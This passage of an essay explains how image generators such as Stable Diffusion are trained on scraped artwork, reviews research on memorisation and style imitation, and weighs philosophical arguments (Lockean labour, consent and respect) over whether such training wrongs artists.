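# Training art generators on artists' unpaid work, and whether AI-made art is worth less than human-made art

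## How image generators use artists' work, and the three claims in dispute

An image generator is a computer model that produces a new picture from a written request, called a prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of existing pictures with captions, called the training data. Three systems brought the technology to a wide public in 2022. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, offered DALL-E 2, and Midjourney offered a generator of the same name. The British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run at home. Much of the training data came from the open web, and developers had mostly neither asked nor paid the people who made the pictures.

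In August 2022, Jason Allen won first place in a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture generated mostly by Midjourney. According to *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024), people first argued over whether Allen had cheated, and some asked whether such a picture was art at all. Artists then organised a protest movement, charging that the generators depend on theft. To judge any of these complaints, one has to know how developers collect artists' pictures from the web and use them to train a model.

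### From web page to picture

This section uses Stable Diffusion as its example because outsiders could download both the model and the list its training pictures came from. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, built that list, LAION-5B, by scraping, the automatic collection of pictures and text from public web pages. As *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes, the researchers started from Common Crawl, an archive that has copied public web pages since 2008. They searched the pages' code for pictures with "alt-text", the short description that a website attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines, so they did not have to write captions themselves. They removed pairs whose text was under five characters or whose picture was under five kilobytes. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to remove every pair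 below a set score. The filtering removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. The researchers did not filter pictures by who owned them or whether the owner agreed.

LAION published web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves, and advised people to use the list only for academic research. A company that wants to train a model needs the pictures. Getty Images, an agency that licenses photographs, sued Stability in London, and the High Court of Justice set out Stability's account of how it got them in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). According to that account, the training process downloaded each picture, stored a copy on Amazon's servers and made further temporary copies in the memory of the chips that did the training. Stability accepted that at least some of the pictures came from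 Getty's websites. Training therefore involved copying whole pictures, whether or not the finished model contains copies of them.

(LAION-5B is by now a historical example. It went offline for a time after researchers reported that it contained child sexual abuse material, as Goetze notes, and the court observed that the public descriptions of Stability's later XL models no longer record how the company trained them.)

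Training itself is a long exercise in removing noise. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the recipe. Take a picture *x*, which to a computer is a list of numbers, and mix it with random noise *ε*:

*x′* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

The number *a* sets the mixture, from 1 (only the picture) to 0 (only noise). A neural network receives the noisy picture *x′*, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise that was added. The training software squares the difference between the prediction and the real noise, adjusts the network slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with another picture and noise level. When the noise is light, the network can rely on what is still visible, but when heavy noise hides most of the picture, a good prediction depends on the caption and on patterns the network has learned from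 other pictures with similar captions, such as how light falls on water or where a dragon's wings join its body.

Those regularities end up in the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights start out random and are adjusted during training. The first public Stable Diffusion had 890 million of them. To generate a picture, the software runs the same process from pure noise, with no original to recover. The network predicts which part is noise given the prompt, the software removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a picture is there. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing, and decodes the result at the end. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the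 network with a newer type. It still generates pictures by removing noise.

### What remains of one picture

The model does not need its training pictures at hand to generate an image. Sandberg's essay *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake*, from autumn 2022, described everything the model had absorbed as a single "opaque four gigabyte file". Carlini and colleagues put the training set at 160 million pictures, so dividing the file evenly would give each picture about 25 bytes, whereas LAION had discarded any file under 5,000 bytes. The High Court stated that the model does not store its training data. The philosopher Matthew Silk, in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art* (2025), calls a single picture's effect on the output infinitesimal. An artist's work is also hard to remove because it survives as faint correlations among a vast quantity of numbers, and Sandberg pointed out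 that nobody could at that time remove a single artist from the model.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper explain that a model's weights hold statistical relationships, and that for some works these are strong enough for the model to produce the work again. This ability to reproduce a training picture almost exactly is called memorisation.

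Carlini and colleagues gave the classic demonstration that image generators can reproduce pictures they were trained on. They expected a model to memorise pictures that appeared many times in its training data, so they took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so when ten or more of the 500 came out nearly identical, they compared those with the training data. By a strict numerical measure of similarity, the model had reproduced 94 training pictures, or roughly one in 3,700 of those most at risk. Counting near-copies identified by eye raised the total to 109. Most of them had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data. Photographs of recognisable people made up 58% of the extracted pictures, products, logos and posters made up most of the rest, and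 other art and graphics came to about a tenth. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced training pictures at a higher rate, for 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, and it also reproduced three pictures that appeared only once in its training data.

Later measurements mostly support the role of repetition. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small models on sets of different sizes and drew 500 samples from each. The model trained on 100 pictures produced 483 copies, the one trained on 500 produced 103, and the one trained on 1,000 produced two. A model trained on 50,000 pictures copied none of the 2,000 they checked it against. A picture that appears hundreds of times across the web is in effect part of a small training set, where copying is more common.

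Majhi and Bagchi also re-examined Stable Diffusion v1.4, the August 2022 version. Earlier audits had counted any output above a certain similarity score as a copy, without measuring how often such scores occur by chance. When Majhi and Bagchi used pictures that the model had not memorised as a baseline, 36 of 61 pictures from a standard test collection still counted as copied. That collection consists of pictures already known or thought to be memorised, so the proportion does not show how common copying is. Sometimes the model reproduces only a layout. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered from the same version a furnished room that online shops had repeatedly used to display different paintings. The room came back intact, but the art on its wall kept changing.

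The evidence on newer models is thinner but more reassuring. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copying is much rarer in models whose developers first removed duplicates from the training data, though Stable Diffusion 2.0 still copies layouts. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often reproduced Getty's watermark in new pictures because so many of their training images carried it. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, however, the court saw no real-world evidence that British users had encountered the watermark in later versions. A model whose output is new on the whole can still produce a rare copy, so *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) recommends searching for individual copies as well as comparing the output in bulk.

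### Imitating a named artist

Most of the artists who protested were worried about imitation of their style, not near-copies of a particular picture. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons, wizards and stormy landscapes, has illustrated for *Dungeons & Dragons*, *Magic: The Gathering* and several video games. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, his name was one of the most popular terms in its users' prompts. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* cites a count of about 93,000 uses from Lexica, a website that collects prompts. That was roughly ten times as many as for Picasso, Van Gogh or Leonardo. According to Sandberg, there were soon far more pictures in Rutkowski's style than Rutkowski himself had made.

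Captions on the web often include the artist's name, and image generators learn it the same way they learn other words. If a few hundred pictures are captioned with the name "Greg Rutkowski", training links the name to what those pictures have in common, perhaps a palette, a kind of brushwork and a way of lighting a monster from behind. A prompt with the name in it then steers the removal of noise toward those features, and the result can be a scene that Rutkowski never painted. Users also combine names. For his own role-playing games, Sandberg asked for pictures jointly by the painters Roberto Ferri and Thomas Cole and the film director Zack Snyder, and got something unlike the work of any of them.

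Tests for memorisation are designed to find near-copies of training images, so they miss imitations of an artist's style. When Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable one, but they did not count it because it was at least twice as far from every training image as their limit allowed. A new dragon in Rutkowski's style would not count either. A developer could therefore remove every duplicate and prevent every near-copy, and Rutkowski would still have much the same grievance. In 2023 he told the magazine Creative Bloq that he was "shocked and anxious", for other artists as well as for himself. The magazine quotes him in *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney*, which reports a later count of Midjourney prompts. The practice of naming artists in prompts had plainly spread by then, and the film director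 Wes Anderson's name appeared in 92,378 of the prompts.

### Three claims that can come apart

Someone who says that AI art is bad may mean that training on artists' unpaid work wrongs the artists, or that a picture is worth less when no person is expressing anything through it. Or they may be predicting that buyers dislike AI art enough to limit its commercial use. People who hold one of these views often hold all three, and much public argument shifts from one to another without notice. Silk asks critics to keep the economic complaint separate from the aesthetic one.

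His test is to imagine a model trained only on art that nobody owns any longer, or an artist who trains a model only on their own pictures. Something close to this is already on sale. In 2023 Getty launched a generator trained only on the agency's licensed library. This makes it a licensed model, one trained only on pictures whose owners gave permission or that nobody owns. Suppose every photographer in the library had gladly agreed and received a fair price. The complaint about training would be gone, but a person who values pictures as messages from one human being to another would find the output just as empty as before, and perhaps nobody would value it at all.

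Unfair training can also produce pictures that people value. A company might scrape the work of a million painters against their express wishes and build a model whose pictures people love. The scraping would still be unfair, but that would not show that people were mistaken about the pictures. Largely for this reason, Goetze argues the case about theft without addressing whether the output is art.

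Unlike the other two claims, the claim about buyers can be settled by sales and prices. If a publisher drops an AI-made book cover after readers complain, it loses the use of the cover even if the readers were wrong about how the developers got their data and about the cover's worth. Shoppers may also go on buying what they believe was made unfairly, as many do with cheap clothes. How well AI pictures sell therefore doesn't show whether the training wronged artists.

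The moral claim, that training on artists' unpaid work wrongs them, has to hold even if the output is as good as a human artist's, though this assumption makes it harder to defend. In 2021 the best programs managed only narrow subjects such as anime faces and cats, or produced distorted scenes. By April 2022, Sandberg recalls, many people online refused to believe that DALL-E 2's pictures were not by a human. Whether viewers can actually tell the difference is a question for experiments. But an argument that relies on flaws such as six-fingered hands and muddy backgrounds fails once a newer model fixes them. "As good" here covers only what a viewer can see in the picture. It leaves open whether two pictures that look equally good could differ in worth because of how they were made.

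## The argument that training takes artists' labour and property

The artist Molly Crabapple told the American news programme *60 Minutes* that generative AI was "the greatest art heist in history". Bonner (2026) quotes and disputes this charge in *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI*. The complaint by the artists who sued Stability AI, as quoted by The Art Newspaper (2024), describes image generators as built on "billions of artworks copied from the internet", with a new price attached. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze concedes that most ordinary meanings of theft do not fit what the developers did, but defends the charge in one sense, that they took artists' labour.

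### Heists, plagiarism and labour

Goetze defines an art heist as the unauthorised removal of artworks from their proper place, which is wrong because the owner no longer has them. Scraping leaves the file on the artist's website unchanged. Bonner cites Thomas Jefferson's 1813 remark that taking an idea from someone is like lighting a candle from theirs, which burns as brightly as before. Goetze agrees that nothing has been removed, but reads "heist" as emphasis and accuses critics of bad faith if they address only the word's literal meaning. That is a little unfair to the critics, since Crabapple went on to say that the companies "stole billions and billions of images".

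Plagiarists steal credit by claiming to have made what someone else made. A user might receive a near-copy of a picture the generator memorised and sign it, but this happens too rarely to condemn image generators in general. If a student in a digital painting class hands in a generated picture as their own work, Goetze counts that as deceiving the teacher, not as stealing from the artists in the training data. The student would have done nothing wrong if the assignment had been to write a good prompt.

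Imitation of style is a harder case. Rutkowski and others say that interest in their commissioned work has dropped since generators learned to imitate them. Sarah Andersen, one of the artists suing Stability, draws a simple black-and-white webcomic, and far-right trolls had already edited her strips to carry racist messages when she learned that generators could mimic her drawing. Goetze takes these harms seriously but doesn't rest the case on them. Artists imitate one another while they learn, and the line between inspiration and a rip-off is blurred even among people. The law mostly leaves style alone. Silk gives the example of *Cuphead*, a video game that borrows openly from early Disney cartoons without infringing anything. And a user who asks for a duck on the moon imitates no one in particular, whereas the protesters object to the generator itself, whatever anyone asks it for. (Adam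 Moore, whose 2026 book defends intellectual property, nonetheless expects the dispute to end up there. Schwartz (2026), in *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI*, reports Moore's view that AI copies a person's "look and feel" without technically breaking copyright law.)

Goetze's argument about labour is that one party takes the finished product of another's work and pays nothing. This is simpler than Karl Marx's argument that employers pay workers less than the full value of their work and keep the difference, which they can do because they own the means of production and the workers have only their labour to sell. Artists are not in that position with Stability or Midjourney, since they own or license their tools and never sold the developers anything.

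Goetze takes the idea from a 2022 post by the digital artist Neimeister, who compared AI art to bread. Defenders of AI say that bread is bread and that customers will buy whichever loaf is better. But bakers have to buy wheat, and in Neimeister's comparison AI developers have built robots that harvest a farmer's field without asking and deliver the wheat to the bakers. The farmer, who is trying to pay the rent, has a complaint however good the bread is.

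### The argument from Locke

The English philosopher John Locke explained private property in the seventeenth century by starting from the person. People own themselves, he argued, and therefore own the work they do. Whoever works on something that nature left open to everyone has "joined to it something that is his own", and so comes to own the result. Goetze extends this from fields to pictures. Written out in steps, the argument is:

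1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who mixes their labour with materials that are free for all to use owns what they make.
3. Artists make pictures by working on such materials: ideas, stories, techniques, and old works in the public domain.
4. So artists own their pictures.
5. To use what someone owns without their permission is to take what is theirs.
6. Developers trained image generators on artists' pictures without permission.
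7. So developers took what belongs to the artists.

The developers' own hard work doesn't justify the taking. A thief who bakes a superb cake from stolen grain has no right to the cake, because he had no right to the grain. A century after Locke, Denis Diderot made a similar but stronger case for authors, since he thought a person's thoughts and feelings were the most precious part of them. If those do not belong to their author, he wrote, nobody owns anything. Goetze means all this as a moral argument. American law gives no copyright for effort alone, but Goetze claims that artists have a right that policy ought to recognise.

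Step 6, about what developers did, is true of Stable Diffusion but false of models trained on licensed work, so the argument doesn't apply to those models. The problems are in premises 2 and 5.

### Testing the premises

Some philosophers would reject premise 2 because making art is enjoyable. Locke speaks of the "pains" of labour, and if property is a reward for pains, painters who enjoy their work have not earned any property. Goetze reasonably replies that people who enjoy physical work still own what they produce, and that long stretches of making art are unpleasant anyway. Locke's deeper reason for tying property to labour is that people own themselves, whether or not they suffer.

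Robert Nozick's doubt is more serious. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asked why mixing something I own with something I don't should make the second thing mine. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice without coming to own the sea. Goetze mentions the objection in a sentence and sets it aside as a matter for Locke scholars, but it bears directly on training. Most of what makes a finished painting worth having came from the painter, so the painting isn't much like the sea. But a model learns regularities from it, such as how fog softens a hillside or how armour catches the light, and the painter shares those with thousands of others. So one can accept that painters own their paintings and still doubt that they own everything there is to learn from them.

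Locke's theory may even limit a right based on labour to the labour invested. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) uses this limit to argue against giving users of generators ownership of the output. Users worked on the prompt, so they can claim the prompt and any later edits. By the same reasoning, a painter's labour supports a claim to the painting more easily than a claim over a model that also learned from a hundred million other pictures.

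Jefferson's candle also threatens premise 5, because if the artist still has the picture, it is unclear what anyone has taken. Goetze replies that theft need not deprive anyone of anything, and that all kinds of theft involve using a thing without the consent of a person with a claim to it. This reply has some force. If my neighbour rides my bicycle every night while I sleep and returns it clean by morning, I have lost nothing and can still object. But I need the right to refuse because two people can't ride a bicycle to different places at once, whereas any number of people can use a picture. Goetze accepts that scarcity is a problem only for material things, so the comparison with wheat, which the farmer does lose, cannot explain why an artist's ownership should extend to training. Neimeister's post gives a separate reason, since the farmer there complains of losing part of an income, but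 that is a complaint about competition.

Defenders of training also argue that each artist's part in a model is too small to matter. Castro's *Critics of Generative AI Are Worrying About the Wrong IP Issues* gives the example of Thomas Kinkade, the most frequent artist in a sample of 12 million of the more attractive pictures used for Stable Diffusion, with 9,268 pictures. Castro divides this by a total of 600 million training pictures and gets about 0.0015%, which assumes that no Kinkade appeared outside the sample. Within the sample his share was about 0.08%, fifty times as large, though still tiny. But premise 5 doesn't specify an amount. Someone who takes one grain from each of a billion farmers has taken a barnful of other people's wheat, even if no farmer has lost enough to complain about. A small share limits what one artist could reasonably ask for, but doesn't show that the developer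 took nothing.

How much a picture matters also depends on how unusual it is. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose that a generated work infringes on an existing one if the generator could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Suppose that pictures differed only in darkness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a generator could make any blend of the works it was trained on. If it were trained on works at 2, 3, 5 and 9, it could make anything from 2 to 9. Removing the 5 would not change that range, but removing the 9 would leave it unable to make anything darker than 5.

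Liang and Lu prove that as the collection grows, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero, provided that extremely unusual works are exponentially rare. If they are more common, some outputs may still depend on single works however large the collection gets. So the claim that one picture hardly matters is right about most pictures but can be wrong about truly original ones. The claim is also harder to make about an artist than about a picture. If an illustrator has made three hundred similar paintings, no single one might be indispensable, but a generator trained on none of them could not imitate the illustrator at all.

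### Artists learn from other artists

Even if all of these problems can be fixed, the argument still seems to prove too much. An art student might fill a sketchbook with copies of a living illustrator's dragons, learn from them how a wing folds, and later sell original dragon drawings to the same publishers. The student has used the product of the illustrator's labour without permission or payment, and now competes for the same commissions. By premise 5 the student is a thief, and since nearly every artist has at some time learned this way, nearly all art is theft. If that is absurd, and the student did nothing wrong, it is hard to see what a developer did wrong by training a model on the same drawings. Goetze openly states the dilemma that either much or all of art is theft, or none of it is, including AI art.

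Boyd (2024), in *When Is Fair Use “Fair” for AI (and When Is It “Use”)?*, lays out the defenders' reasoning. People may look at, read and listen to as much as they like, use what they learn to make new things, and profit from the results. The amount they take in and the speed at which they do it make no moral difference. On this view, an AI system does the same and differs only in quantity and speed, so a company that builds one does nothing impermissible. Bonner points out that nobody accuses Cormac McCarthy of robbing Hemingway, though McCarthy acknowledged the debt. Castro adds that a museum does not charge future painters more than its other visitors.

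Nina Paley, an American animator who released the film *Sita Sings the Blues* for anyone to copy, says that no art is theft. In *Soul and Intention*, Paley argues that originality does not exist, that artists copy and draw on the same pool of culture as the machines, and that AI "derives faster and better than humans". Paley also calls people who treat that shared culture as private property fools, which amounts to rejecting premise 2 for art altogether. The position is consistent, but it seems to leave a painter with no complaint against a shop that prints the painter's pictures on mugs and keeps the money.

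Few companies or policy analysts would go that far. Castro doesn't, and calls streaming a pirated film "clearly theft", much like watching a shoplifted DVD, but regards training as learning. Anyone who holds both views needs to explain how piracy differs from learning.

Other writers worry more about drawing the line too strictly. giovanh (2025), in *why training ai cant be ip theft*, grants that artists have a legitimate complaint but thinks answering it with a new property right would be dangerous. Inference Magazine's *bohemians at the gate* discusses Kawano, an artist who made work modelled on Piet Mondrian's. If Mondrian had owned his building blocks as well as his canvases, Kawano and every later artist who wanted to use them would have needed permission.

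### Notes from the Louvre

The obvious difference between a pirate and a learner is that the pirate ends up with a copy of the film. Shoemaker's *Is AI Art Theft?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024) defends this distinction with a thought experiment. Someone inspects every sculpture in the Louvre and writes a detailed journal describing them in general terms, covering the range of heights, the materials, the motifs, the curves and shadows, and which of these tend to go together. The visitor then sells the journal to a friend who sculpts. Neither the journal nor any passage in it is a copy of a sculpture. In Shoemaker's view, an image generator is related to its training pictures in the same way, because it doesn't contain them or consult them when it makes a new one.

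Shoemaker thinks copyright law is right to forbid only copying. A right against every profitable use of a picture would resemble a patent, which lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention. But patents are hard to obtain (only 55.8% of American applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded), whereas anyone who draws something original gets copyright immediately. If every drawing had the force of a patent, artists would need licences for the pictures that inspired them, and Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay large rights holders far more than they received. A narrower right, against AI training alone, would avoid this. But Shoemaker calls it ad hoc, as far as unpaid use is concerned, because human artists also use earlier art without paying.

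The comparison is weakest on how the visitor gathered the notes, because Stability, by its own account, downloaded and stored whole pictures. A closer parallel would be a visitor who makes a full-size cast of every sculpture, takes the casts home, writes the journal from them and perhaps destroys them afterwards. The US Copyright Office takes the view that discarding the data after training does not affect whether the copying infringed, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Works may also be copied more than once. Copyright Society's *Meyer Lecture* (2025) raises the question of how often this happens when one group assembles a collection, another annotates it and a third receives it for training.

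*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) treats copying during training and copying in the output as separate problems, and Shoemaker's case is much stronger on output. Shoemaker argues that the copies developers make during training communicate nothing to an audience, so nobody is publishing the artist's work against the artist's will. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks of a picture as its maker's speech, but it doesn't address premise 5, which covers both public and private use.

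Stable Diffusion has memorised a small number of pictures that were repeated many times in its training data. It can reproduce these precisely enough that it is fair to say the model contains copies of them. The claim that it "contains no copies" is therefore false, though it is close to true for nearly every individual artist.

Goetze still faces the dilemma, because the art student makes copies too. *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, from Copyright Alliance, quotes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who rejects the human comparison, arguing that machines make copies and people don't work that way. Yet Ginsburg's own example is a student who sketches Velázquez's *Las Meninas* to study it, and nobody would call that student an infringer. If it's acceptable for the student to make private copies for learning, then copying alone doesn't make training wrong,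 and Ginsburg's objection depends on the massive scale of the copying.

### What separates the student from the company

Goetze declines to reply that people are creative and machines are not. One version of that reply holds that generators are deterministic and human creativity is not, and Goetze doesn't want the ethics of scraping to depend on whether human choices are free of prior causes. Boyd makes the more modest point that listening and studying are things people do, so a defender who uses those words for a computer program has assumed the likeness the argument was supposed to establish. Udio, which makes a music generator, has written, for example, that its model "listened" to recordings just as students do. Boyd's point puts the burden of proof back on the defender, though it leaves the relevant difference unspecified.

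Payment may be a more concrete difference between human learning and AI training. Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, observes that people pay in some way for most of the protected works they learn from, whether by buying books and tickets, sharing costs through libraries or sitting through advertisements. Castro would say that they pay for access and never for the learning itself, which is true. But a company that claims the freedoms of a human learner should then pay for access as human learners do. University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?* reverses the comparison, arguing that if AI companies may download nearly any protected work because their models learn from it, everyone should be able to use the same excuse. The point is strongest against developers who trained on pirated books. It is weaker for a picture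 that an artist posted for anyone to view free, although a scraper still avoids the advertisements that a human viewer might sit through.

James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) considers giving artists something like the patent that Shoemaker feared. When a person learns from a picture, their freedom of thought would normally outweigh the artist's right. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so the artist's right would stand. This neatly avoids the dilemma, since artists could object to a company's training without also being able to object to a student's learning. But McIntyre doubts that creators have such far-reaching rights, and prefers an argument based on the rights of website owners, who may ban scrapers much as a gallery may ban cameras. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), Bozenhard objects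 that this protects website owners rather than artists. Most artists show their work on platforms they don't control, and Meta has trained its own models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007.

Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", the responsibility that creators bear for how they use one another's work. We praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with Homer, blame a plagiarist, and can ask either of them for reasons. Nobody can sensibly praise, blame or question a model in this way. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on this practice, because concern for attribution and originality would fade without it. The difference between creators and models is real, but it seems to me to concern the wrong party, because artists accuse companies, which consist of people who chose what to scrape and can be asked why. Bozenhard considers this reply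 and answers that responsibility might then be spread over too many people. That would make blame harder to assign, but it is hardly a reason to think that no one is answerable. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow.

Legislators could give copyright holders a new right over AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes this, and justifies it by the vast amount of material that such systems can process. Whether that distinction is principled or the ad hoc kind that Shoemaker warned of depends on why the amount should matter.

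A good answer to the comparison with human students must identify a difference between the student and the company, not just between the student's brain and the company's model. That difference must matter for some reason besides the wish to protect artists from a new technology, and it must still allow students to learn from other artists' pictures. To support a charge of taking, the answer must also explain what the company owes specifically to the artists whose pictures it used. Goetze proposes that developers broke the understanding on which artists share their work, and that generators compete at a speed and scale no student could match. But competition on that scale would equally hurt an illustrator whose pictures no developer had scraped.

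## The argument from consent and respect

Glaze is a program that alters pictures to confuse any model trained on them. Discussing it with *The New York Times*, the artist Karla Ortiz said that artists were "taking our consent back". Ortiz said of the work developers had already collected, "It feels like my identity." Neither remark mentions lost commissions. Goetze draws on both in *AI Art is Theft* for an argument that doesn't depend on what artists lose. Goetze tries to explain why a company needs permission to learn from a picture when an art student does not.

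### The terms on which artists share

Goetze starts from Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A customer uses a baker to get bread, but the baker has agreed to the sale for reasons of their own. A developer who takes an illustrator's pictures without asking has given the illustrator's wishes no weight. On this view, that is disrespectful even if the illustrator never finds out and earns as much as before.

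By itself the rule seems to demand too much. Artists don't write to one another for permission before practising from each other's work, and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman have long complained that copyright stifles new work with demands of this kind. So Goetze adds an account of when people have to ask. The whole argument runs:

1. People share things under common expectations about what others will do with them.
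2. Anyone may use what others have shared in the expected ways without asking, but needs explicit permission to go further.
3. Artists posted their pictures so that people could see them and learn from them.
4. Training an image generator goes further than that.
5. So developers needed explicit permission, and by going ahead without it they failed to respect the artists.

Much of the support for this argument comes from *Big Data Justice* (Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues, 2021), which four political theorists wrote before image generators reached the public. They argue that people who put information online "did not and could not anticipate" that it would train AI systems. According to Goetze, they also hold that it is generally wrong to take information from others. For example, it is wrong to copy someone's notes in secret, even if the copier puts them to good use. Goetze adds that Facebook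 members post personal details for their friends and then find that the company uses them to target advertisements.

Privacy theorists call this approach contextual integrity. Downes, summarising an article on student data, contrasts it with a "harm approach", in which only the damage done by using the data matters. If a school passed its pupils' essays to an advertiser, it would break the expectations under which the pupils wrote them, even if no pupil was worse off.

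The comparison with human learning does little to weaken the argument, because a student who copies an illustrator's dragons for practice is doing what the illustrator expected people to do.

### Whose expectations count

The weak point is the claim that going beyond an expectation requires permission. Suppose a painter hangs a canvas in the front window for the neighbours to enjoy, and a passing botanist records the flowers in it for a study of popular taste. The painter never expected this, but it is hard to see any wrong in it. If the painter added a card forbidding rivals to learn from the picture, a student walking by would have little duty to obey it. One artist's wishes can't bind strangers, so the argument has to appeal to a shared practice. The secret copying of notes is also a poor parallel, because the notes were private and the artists had published their work.

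Publishing doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who walks down a street accepts being seen by strangers, but not being filmed every day for a year by a company that sells the footage. They can object even though the company never promised not to film them. So expectations can bind strangers, at least when breaking them affects something that people have good reason to control. Goetze thinks this applies to creative work, because it is personal and because people find it hard to keep their self-respect when others systematically ignore their wishes. This is convincing for Ortiz, but less so for a photographer who has uploaded hundreds of impersonal pictures of office supplies.

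Writers also disagree about what to assume when a use is so new that no practice covers it. Goetze says developers must ask permission. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, assumes the opposite, that anyone with lawful access to information may analyse it and build on it. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, also rejects a duty to get explicit permission, relying on the comparison with human creators.

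Search engines also copied the web's pictures for profit without asking, at a time when no norm allowed it, yet few artists feel wronged by them. Goetze could reply that a search engine sends viewers to the artist, which is what the artist posted the picture for, whereas a generator gives viewers a reason not to visit. That seems to explain the difference, but it also means that a use can be unforeseen and still acceptable. The fact that nobody anticipated AI training therefore proves less than Spiekermann and colleagues suggest.

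*Some Thoughts on AI Art*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, considers the objection that artists are making up a rule because they fear for their jobs. According to this objection, not even science fiction writers had agreed that training on artists' unpaid work was unethical before the current complaints. The essay answers partly from its writer's memory of planning image generators in about 2014, when it seemed natural to get artists' permission or use works out of copyright, though the writer admits that hindsight may have coloured this. The essay also notes that academics ask before reprinting someone else's figure, but reprinting is closer to copying than to training. Its better point is that people already distrusted companies that harvest their users' data without telling them. The artists' complaint could be a new case of that older rule.

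There is a little evidence about artists' own norms. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, whom they recruited through Reddit and Twitter, between March and May 2024. The participants' work ranged from illustration and fan fiction to crochet, and only one of them made a living mainly from art. Nine disliked generative AI, most of them strongly, while four were neutral and two liked it, though the recruitment notice had invited both positive and negative attitudes. A sample like this can't show how common any view is among artists, but the interviews record people's reasons in some detail.

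One participant, a fan artist, compared scraping with "tracing", which means copying another fan artist's picture directly without consent or credit. Fan artists condemn this, but some publish "bases", template drawings meant for others to draw over, and nobody objects to tracing those. Whether tracing is acceptable therefore depends on what the maker shared the drawing for. Goetze's argument works the same way, and here the rule applies between people. The parallel is imperfect because tracing reproduces a single drawing and training usually doesn't. The interviews also took place well after the protests began, so they are weak evidence of what artists expected when they posted pictures in 2015.

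### Accepting the terms, and going on posting

Developers may argue that artists consented when they ticked a box to join a website, but that agreement was with the website, not with Stability. The argument is stronger for a platform that trains its own models on its users' posts, as Meta does, though someone who joined Facebook in 2007 can hardly have meant to agree to image generators. According to Bozenhard, users in many countries have no practical way to opt out, and many artists can't realistically leave because their audience is on the platform. An agreement isn't void just because one side needed it more, but agreeing to terms in order to be seen at all is poor evidence of what an artist wants.

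The designer Louie Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, also points out that websites don't ask for proof of ownership and that people constantly post work that isn't theirs. A fan who reposts a painting can accept the site's terms but can't give permission on the painter's behalf.

The argument is harder to make when people have granted a written licence. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia release their text under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, including businesses. *Mining the commons* describes mass scraping as breaking the bargain with them, "legally fine, but not ethically", because they can't allow use for the public good while refusing corporate use. But they did allow corporate use in writing, and it would be odd if an unwritten expectation could cancel that. Artists who only posted a picture signed no such licence, so they have a stronger complaint.

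Working illustrators now know about scraping, but knowing that something will happen when they upload a picture is different from agreeing to it. A cyclist who parks in a street full of thieves has not given the bicycle away. To make this reply, Goetze has to be more careful about the word "expectation". If it means a prediction, artists now expect scraping, and the argument fails for all new work. It has to mean what people think others are entitled to do.

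In that sense, many creators have not changed their minds. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books carry statements on their copyright pages forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but nobody could read them as permission. One artist whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed said that fan fiction writers put similar notes at the top of their stories, but doubted that the notes stopped anybody. Another no longer posts art online and shares it only "person to person".

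Most artists stay and post no notice, and their silence is harder to interpret. Creative Commons, which writes widely used free licences, says that creators often see only two choices, letting anyone use their work without restriction or closing off access altogether. The writer Molly White observes that people who put up barriers against bad actors often shut out the readers they wanted to reach. An artist who keeps posting because the alternative is having no audience has accepted a risk, which is far from giving permission. If a website offered a refusal setting that artists could easily find and had reason to trust, leaving it off would be much closer to permission.

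### Artists who have died

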